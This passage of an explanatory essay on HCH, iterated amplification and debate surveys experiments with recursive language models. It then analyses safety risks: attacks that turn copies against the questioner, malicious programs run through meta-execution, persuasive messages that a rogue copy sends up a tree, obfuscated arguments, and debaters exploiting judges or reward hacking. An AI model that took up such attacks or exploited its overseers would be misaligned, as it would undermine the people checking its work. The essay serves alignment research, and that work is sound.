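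Hubinger's proof relies on a human who can carry out any polynomial-time step. Yang and colleagues show that a Transformer of fixed size can do the work of each copy. Their theorem guarantees that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training will find them.

The running time is also enormous. In the main construction, the number of calls can grow like 4^T for a program that takes T steps, because copies repeat each other's work and the basic model doesn't store answers.

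The theorem is easier to appreciate next to the alternatives. Most models reason by **chain of thought**, in which a single copy writes its steps into one growing text. (Despite the name, this isn't a chain of copies.) Others condense the text whenever it gets too long and continue from the summary. With a context of polynomial length, the limits are as follows:

| How the model works | What it can solve |
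|---|---|
| One text that only grows | P |
| One text that the model condenses as it goes | PSPACE |
| Separate contexts, with a fixed number open at once | PSPACE |
| Separate contexts, with no limit on how many are open | EXP |

The third row is compatible with the results for weak HCH, where a short chain of copies reaches only P, because the two define depth differently. Yang and colleagues count the contexts open at the same moment, while depth in HCH counts every copy along the chain. In their construction, a copy works for a while, writes a compact record of its progress, and returns a request for a successor to continue from that record. The context above starts the successor and keeps no trace of the previous copy. This needs only two open contexts at a time, but there can be exponentially many copies in succession. In HCH the same process is an exponentially long chain, which does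 reach PSPACE. Ought called this process iteration.

Recursion therefore needs more than polynomially many open contexts to solve problems that condensing can't. With only polynomially many, the model stays within PSPACE, as a weak HCH tree of polynomial depth does. The abstract's claim that recursion is strictly more powerful than any method confined to one text holds only if PSPACE and EXP differ, which nobody has proved.

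### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on logic puzzles first. One asks whether five scientists can each decide whether to join a project so that a list of conditions holds. Four of the conditions concern only Alice and Carol:

1. Alice joins or Carol doesn't.
2. Alice doesn't join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice doesn't join or Carol doesn't.

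The model tries "Alice joins" and calls a copy to work out the rest. Condition 2 now requires Carol to join and condition 4 forbids it, so the copy returns "No". The model then tries "Alice doesn't join". Condition 3 now requires Carol to join and condition 1 forbids it, so this also fails, and the answer to the puzzle is no. Every copy receives the original puzzle as well as its own subquestion.

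A model with three billion parameters was trained on worked solutions in this form, using only easy and medium puzzles. It then solved 98% of new easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, with 100 puzzles in each group. Guessing would get half of them right. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, solved 88%, 65% and 51%.

This comparison is weak evidence about recursion, because the small model was trained on thousands of tokens of worked solutions to this kind of puzzle, while the larger ones had only a prompt. A fair test would use the same solutions to train a model that writes everything into one text, but Yang and colleagues didn't report such a test for the logic puzzles.

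They did for Go, where the task was to determine whether the player to move on a four-by-four board can force a win. This requires following many lines of play. Three identical small networks learned from the same positions and the same proofs from an exact solver. The first saw the full text of the proof so far. The second also worked in a single text but could erase each finished part and keep only its result. The third used call and return. The test measured whether a network could predict every token of the solver's proof, given the correct text before it.

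| Method | Proofs like those in training | Longer proofs | Most tokens visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| One text with erasing | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Call and return | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The longer proofs were about ten times as long as those in training. In the recursive format they averaged 9,876 tokens, spread over 316 contexts. The recursive network got 38.5% of them right, with a single wrong token enough to fail a proof. If mistakes are independent, that corresponds to very roughly one mistake in 10,000 tokens.

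The three networks performed much more similarly when Yang and colleagues checked only whether they named the right winner. On positions like those in training, all three did so at least 96% of the time. When the networks also had to produce a valid proof of their own, the recursive network succeeded on 96.9% of positions, the one with erasing on 90.6%, and the chain-of-thought one on 81.6%. A model can evidently learn to name the winner without learning the search. This matters for amplification, which also trains on final answers.

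### Why seeing less can help

A short context saves space, and the Go results suggest it may also make the right method easier to learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. Some functions call themselves once per step and others combine several results, so the problems include both chains and trees.

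Two networks of nearly identical design were trained on the same calculations. One received the whole record at every step, while the other, the recursive network, received only the current subproblem. The recursive network needed fewer examples to do well on new problems of the same kind, but the other caught up with enough data.

Yang and colleagues give a proof that explains why no large gap should appear here. A Transformer given the whole record can identify the part that belongs to the current subproblem and ignore the rest, using only a few more layers and a constant factor more parameters. Hiding the rest therefore doesn't let a network learn anything it couldn't have learned otherwise.

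Both networks trained on calculations with records of up to 595 tokens, and both correctly solved at least 99.6% of new calculations within that limit. The gap appeared on longer problems.

| Length compared with the limit | Call and return | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 3 times | 95.7–98.6% | 6.2–10.6% |
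| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At twice the limit, chain of thought did about as well as guessing a digit. The recursive network had trouble only with the longest calculations. Some of these contain a subproblem longer than any in training, and without them the network's score in the last row rises to 85.0%. It also stayed accurate when the recursion went more than twice as deep as in training.

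To find out what chain of thought had learned instead, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, part of the calculation produces a number z, squares it twice and adds a second number. During training, they always chose the second number so that the result was z again. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the second number is 2, so the answer is 3. A network that can see the whole record can copy the 3. In the test, the second number might be 5, which makes the correct answer 6. Chain of thought gave the copied number in 92.7% of cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive network was right in 87.3%, and it couldn't see the original 3 when it did the final addition.

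On six such traps, the recursive network scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, while chain of thought scored at most 14.7%. Yang and colleagues designed every trap so that the misleading clue lay outside the current subproblem, and left out versions in which the recursive network could also have found it. The experiment did not measure how common such clues are in ordinary training data.

Weak HCH has the same protection built in, because a copy sees only its question and answers it the same way whatever larger problem it belongs to. A recursive network that has learned to solve a subproblem will solve it wherever it comes up, but this doesn't help with subproblems it has never seen. Strong HCH presumably has less of this protection, because a copy that remembers earlier exchanges can pick up misleading clues from them, but the study didn't test dialogue.

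### A prompt that the model doesn't have to read

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) also gives pointers a practical counterpart by storing the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment. At the start, the model receives only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code to search the prompt, print parts of it, or cut it into pieces and send each piece to another model. The code stores the replies in new variables, and the model can return a variable as its final answer. This lets it return text far longer than it could generate itself, without having processed most of it.

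Zhang and colleagues call the variable's name a "symbolic handle", and it does what #1 does in Ought's version of strong HCH. Each of the other models answers only once, so the system, like Hubinger's version, has pointers to text but no continued dialogue. The code can send out thousands of questions with a short loop, whereas Hugh has to write each one himself. It can also overwrite a variable, which Christiano's rules for messages forbid.

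With a recursion depth of one, the models that receive the pieces are ordinary models that have to read what they get. From depth two onward, they have their own programming environment, so they too can receive a text without reading it. The deeper versions therefore resemble strong HCH most closely.

Zhang and colleagues tried several methods with GPT-5 on four tasks. CodeQA consists of questions about large codebases. BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from several of a thousand documents, which total six to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and count the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition.

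The methods correspond loosely to the combinations of chain and tree with weak and strong HCH:

| Method | Closest form of HCH | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | One copy | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Condensing the text into notes | Linear, weak | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Calls to other models, but the prompt in the main context | Tree, weak | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
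| Prompt as a variable, no calls | Linear, strong | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt as a variable, depth 1 | Tree, strong | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Prompt as a variable, depth 2 | Tree, strong | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Prompt as a variable, depth 3 | Tree, strong | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Storing the prompt as a variable accounts for most of the improvement on three of the four tasks. Calling other models helped little on its own, since the main model first had to read the whole prompt, and on BrowseComp-Plus the prompt didn't fit in its context window. Weak HCH has the same problem with a list of a million numbers.

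Branching made the most difference on OOLONG, where the score rose from 36 to 56. A model has to read every entry to classify it, because code can't. Notes failed completely on OOLONG-Pairs, presumably because a summary drops the details needed to compare each entry with every other. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the notes.

The benefit of branching also depended on the model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, adding one level of calls raised the OOLONG score from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered the CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0.

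### How many levels paid off

With GPT-5, scores kept improving clearly beyond depth one only on OOLONG-Pairs. They rose from 58.0 at depth one to 65.5 at depth two and 76.0 at depth three, while the average cost per question rose only from 33 to 39 cents. But the task has 20 questions, so either increase alone could be chance. On the other three tasks, depths two and three changed little or gave mixed results. The depth is only an upper limit. GPT-5 determines whether to use it, and may not on an easy question.

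*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a replication, found that depth two gave worse results. It ran the same system with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and on a simple search for one item hidden in a long text.

| Model and task | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, search | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi, search | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
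| Kimi, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The most impressive gain, from 0 to 42.1, is misleading. Wang found that DeepSeek on its own had worked out the answers but hadn't written them in the required format. Each score also comes from a single run of 20 questions, which gives a standard error of around ten points for mid-range scores. The drops from depth one to depth two on OOLONG are smaller than that.

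The time clearly increased with depth. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds for a search on its own, 89 seconds at depth one and 345 at depth two. When Wang asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth two replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text. Kimi sometimes returned a line of code that would have printed the answer, rather than the answer itself.

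Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. But the texts in Wang's OOLONG questions were at most 65,536 tokens long, and Kimi could evidently handle them alone, so the extra steps mostly added opportunities for error. Another explanation is that these models had no practice at recursion. The networks trained on call and return coped with hundreds of contexts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their system on unrelated tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. Inexperience was also a problem in Ought's relays.

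### Where the standard of success came from

These experiments provide much more evidence about capability than about alignment. In the logic puzzles, the Go positions and the arithmetic, a program produced every step that the networks learned to imitate, and the program has no values that could be lost or distorted on the way up a tree. The recursive language models mostly use existing models, which already have whatever values and habits their developers gave them. A higher score on OOLONG doesn't show whether splitting the work preserves those values.

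The 2018 experiments come closer, because the network never saw a correct answer to the harder questions. The way the algorithm combined replies implicitly defined what counted as correct, and the network still learned this through many generations of imitation. For HCH to work, the same must hold for a person's goals as well as for shortest paths. But the algorithm always handled replies correctly and consistently, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

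Only the book summaries relied on human judgement throughout. The people who guided the training judged each summary solely against the text it was made from. If a lower summary had reported a dance as an engagement, a higher summary that repeated the error could still get full marks. The summary of the book could therefore be wrong even if every judgement was reasonable, and only the people who had read the whole novel could notice.

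To test HCH more directly, researchers could record how one person splits questions and combines the replies, train a model to do the same, and compare the tree's conclusions with those the person reaches after thinking for much longer. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. At one decision a minute, the person would need 100 to 400 hours to make the 6,000 to 24,000 decisions from the 2018 puzzles. Real questions would probably need more, but today's language models start out far better at imitating people than the 2018 network did.

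## What does each choice cost in safety?

Most features that make HCH more capable also give mistakes and manipulation more ways to reach the top of the tree. Christiano saw the same trade-off in how guarded Hugh is about what he accepts from the machine. A guarded Hugh might accept figures about laser surgery but refuse to read a long essay on why he should have it. He is then harder to mislead but will miss a good argument that takes an essay to explain. Rules about messages, dialogue and branching partly determine what he can accept.

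### Questions too small to hide an attack

In Christiano's terms, an **attack** is a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating with whoever asked it the question. It could be a threat, a trick or an argument for sabotaging the work. Having ten copies consider the same argument doesn't help, because all ten may fall for it. Christiano wanted to combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, and called this **security amplification**.

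He hoped that copies could split a dangerous question into simpler ones until nobody could hide an attack in any of them. To define "simple", he imagines Hugh inventing questions at random by any reasonable method. Half of the time, Hugh thinks of a larger question and picks one of its subquestions. If question Q comes up with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,000 tries has a complexity of about 10 bits.

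Splitting questions tends to lower complexity because many larger questions lead to the same small one. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 subquestions, each gets 1/32 of its parent question's probability. A subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent if at least 32 equally likely questions lead to it, which means it has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from.

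Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. One person who invents a question every 30 seconds produces roughly 200,000 in a working year, so a dedicated team could test 10⁸ questions.

The plan combines short messages with pointers. In weak HCH, a copy would have to describe the event instead of using the pointer [a], which makes the question more specific and leaves more room for an attack.

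With so few possible questions, people could decide in advance how to handle each one. One researcher imagined a safety team writing the right subquestions for 100 million questions, along with code for combining the replies. The "human" in HCH would then be a lookup table, and its safety would come from the team's preparation instead of Hugh's good character. A commenter objected that the team would again have to foresee every serious problem, and some people had hoped HCH would make that unnecessary. A table would also fail on a typo that a person would ignore.

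### What a copy can't notice

A copy who sees only "When did [a] happen?" is unlikely to notice that the larger task is going wrong. Wei Dai argued that a translator can't work from a few words at a time, and he extended the point to **corrigibility**, which here roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Hugh may also need to see the whole situation to judge what is helpful, and if so, small questions would remove the judgement that HCH is supposed to preserve.

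Christiano awarded Dai $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of his approach. He had already accepted that security amplification would leave an "impoverished overseer", able to answer perhaps only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still reason about anything. But even if they could, the group might have lost some of Hugh's values, so this wouldn't answer Dai's objection.

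### Reading a message in pieces

Meta-execution hides even the user's question behind pointers. Christiano illustrates the benefit with a copy that malfunctions whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the phrase appears in a question, a different copy can read each word, and others can work with a description such as "[x] does not satisfy [y]". An attacker would then need to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

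Copies can check a misleading argument in a similar way, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. If they get a wrong answer to one of these questions, they can split that step further. Christiano saw a possible obstacle in an argument that still convinces Hugh when he examines how it convinced him, when he examines that examination, and so on without end. Christiano wasn't sure such an argument would count as an attack, since Hugh would apparently endorse his reasons for believing it.

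A commenter, eric_langlois, raised a more basic problem. Meta-execution can run any program, so the system as a whole can be vulnerable even if no copy is. An attacker could put a harmful program in the input and get the copies to run it. Each copy might only replace one symbol with another, which looks harmless. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R by the same strategy. Christiano gave the comment a $3,000 prize, and later added a note to his original proposal that meta-execution can't provide security amplification on its own.

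### Memories that nobody checks

Ought describes a similar problem that can arise without an attacker. Even if every copy acts sensibly on what it sees, the process may fail because no copy sees the whole. Ought's remedy is a command that turns the whole tree of tasks into data for other copies to inspect. But if copies can't yet solve hard problems in small pieces, they may not be able to analyse a huge tree in small pieces either.

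Dialogue makes testing harder. If there are 10⁸ possible questions, a team can check how Hugh responds to each one. But there are 10⁸⁰ possible conversations of ten questions, which is too many to check, and his last answer may depend on anything in the conversation. A copy of Hugh might come to believe something false in the third exchange and show no sign of it until the tenth. Ought's written workspaces would at least let somebody check a worker's notes.

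Immutable messages reduce this risk, because anyone can trace a bad answer back through the questions and answers to its source. Hugh can also return to @2 if he notices that @3 is behaving strangely.

Dialogue with saved copies can also be a safeguard, like cross-examination in debate. Hugh could ask @2 the same question in two separate conversations and compare the answers. Weak HCH lacks this check because it doesn't keep the copy that gave the answer.

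### A billion chances to go wrong

Suppose each copy makes a serious mistake with probability e, independently of the others, and all N copies must be right. The probability of success is then

(1 − e)ᴺ.

Compare a chain of ten copies with a ten-level tree of about a billion.

| Chance of a mistake per copy | Chain of 10 succeeds | Tree of a billion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | about 1 time in 10^4,364,805 |
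| 1 in a million | 99.999% | about 1 time in 10^434 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.9999999% | 90.5% |

Christiano gave the example that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Ten days of his work would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a day. The tree he thought could discover general relativity has 1.1 billion people working for a day each, so it would include about 1,100 such days.

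A chain of a billion copies would do as badly as the tree, since the formula depends only on how many copies must be right. Branching is risky because it adds copies quickly. But the formula is too pessimistic when a mistake can't change the result or somebody is likely to catch it. For example, Hugh may still make the same decision if one copy misreads a Reddit post about eye surgery.

The usual remedy is redundancy, which Christiano calls **reliability amplification** when the aim is to keep a group cooperative. If three copies do each job and the majority decides, the vote is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, which reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. Voting again among three such groups, and then among three of those larger groups, takes 27 copies per job and reduces the error rate to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. At that rate, a billion jobs would all succeed 99.98% of the time.

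In iterated amplification, voting has to offset the errors that each round adds. Suppose each of the model's replies is wrong with probability e, and Hugh, who makes no mistakes himself, needs ten correct replies. His answer is then wrong with probability of about 10e, and a majority vote among three such answers lowers this to about 300e². The model becomes more reliable from round to round only if 300e² is less than e, which means e must be below 1/300. If Hugh needs just one reply, as in a chain, any error rate below one half is enough. Wide trees therefore need a much more reliable starting model than chains do.

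Voting on open-ended questions has further problems. Christiano imagines that there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting doesn't reduce the 1% risk of a bad answer. A single hostile copy that is much smarter than the other two may also persuade them to agree with it.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

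These calculations assume that copies fail independently, but perfect copies of Hugh asked the same question would all give the same answer, so 27 votes would be no more reliable than one. Christiano suggested asking many variants of a question with different details, which helps if the mistake comes from the wording but not if Hugh is wrong about the subject.

Language models have a similar problem. N votes whose errors have correlation c are worth roughly

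N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for samples from the same model. On those figures, 27 samples are worth between 1.0 and 1.8 independent votes. Voting can still work if the wrong answers are all different, because the right one may get the most votes without a majority.

Using different models doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

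*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows mathematically that extra votes can't reduce the error rate below a limit set by shared errors. A simple model from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how shared errors can cause almost all failures. Nine workers usually err independently, but sometimes a shared problem affects them all. With independent errors of 1%, a direct vote of all nine is wrong about once in 82 million cases. Three groups of three, each reporting only its majority, are wrong about once in 3.8 million. If a shared problem makes each worker fail with 90% probability in 1% of cases, both arrangements are wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a single worker.

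### Competition among messages

Wentworth worries that large trees may select for persuasion. He imagines a copy far down the tree that ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If its argument is compelling enough, the copies above pass it on, whether or not it is correct. A huge tree produces many such messages, and where branches meet, a copy has to choose between them. So the answer at the top may be extremely persuasive even if every copy meant well.

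As a rough measure, suppose each copy reads ten replies and passes upward the one it finds most compelling. After nine rounds, the final reply has been selected from a billion, ten times the number of random questions Christiano felt safe with. Copies in a chain read only one reply each, so this selection doesn't happen, though a persuasive message can still travel all the way up.

Short messages limit how elaborate an argument can be. With pointers, copies of Hugh can pass on a long argument without reading it. The argument then can't persuade them, but they also can't screen it before Hugh opens it.

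Christiano recognised that groups select for certain patterns of behaviour, and thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, although he lacked good tools for analysing the problem. He also described a failure that can occur without any persuasive message. One copy works out what the user wants, and another works out which behaviour best achieves it. Each question is harmless, but together the answers may produce a plan that pursues the user's goals without leaving the user in control. Good intentions may not be enough to avoid this, because Hugh must also understand what kind of optimisation is dangerous.

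Another commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable to persuasion because its copies so rarely test their claims, and proposed giving them a science lab. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if HCH could run experiments. He also expected copies of himself to watch for this kind of selection, though he wasn't confident they would and was more pessimistic about most other people. Experiments seem the stronger defence, because a persuasive argument can't change an experiment's result. But many questions about what Hugh should value can't be settled by experiment.

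### A flaw that nobody can find

Even copies that are watching for bad arguments may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated one. People may know that its conclusion is false and still not know which of its many plausible steps to reject.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who says it has no factors picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and that none is above it. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could keep narrowing the range until she had a factor.

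This example is easy to recognise as suspicious. The more worrying cases came from physics debates between people, where dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every question that Barnes and Christiano studied. An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, so a dishonest debater can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step.

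The problem also makes the complexity results for debate less encouraging, because their proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only arguments that are small enough to check or that remain sound despite several mistakes.

In amplification, a tree can contain errors that are hard to find even if nobody is dishonest. Hugh may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and get plausible but wrong replies. Somebody might have to expand the whole tree to distinguish it from a good one. If a tree had a billion copies of Hugh and one bad answer at the bottom, nearly any random inspection would miss the error.

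### Betting on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. A human judges the final subclaim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

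Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that one range contains the smallest factor but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 10% chance. Alice can't exploit this unless she knows more than he does. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to choose one range, and would usually choose wrongly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that prevents her from gaining on average by making false claims and doesn't need vastly more computation than hers. For an honest Alice to win, she must also be able to answer every subquestion that could arise, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

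For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a majority still supports it after a few studies turn out to be flawed. This argument has ρ = 4. An argument in which all q subclaims must be true has ρ = q, so a long argument that depends on every step does badly. If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her even when she is right, in which case the method rejects a true answer instead of accepting a false one.

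Branching and depth also weaken the guarantees here. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten. Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d levels, which is less than one four-millionth when ρ = 4 and d = 10.

An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which the researchers have since corrected. Barnes was impressed by the formal work but didn't think the method solved her original examples. She had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, since rejecting everything suspicious is easy. The theorem also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob responds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a different protocol with the stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever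 the opponent does.

In the first full training test, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to debate reading-comprehension questions. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that small scale doesn't fully explain these failures, because training can struggle to find a strategy that is optimal in theory. That may be true, but these small models sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

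*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When a weaker model judged a stronger one on mathematics, a simpler form of debate reduced the stronger model's tendency to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, but whether Hugh should accept the risks of eye surgery is a subjective question, and the paper warns that persuasive arguments may be much harder to judge on such questions.
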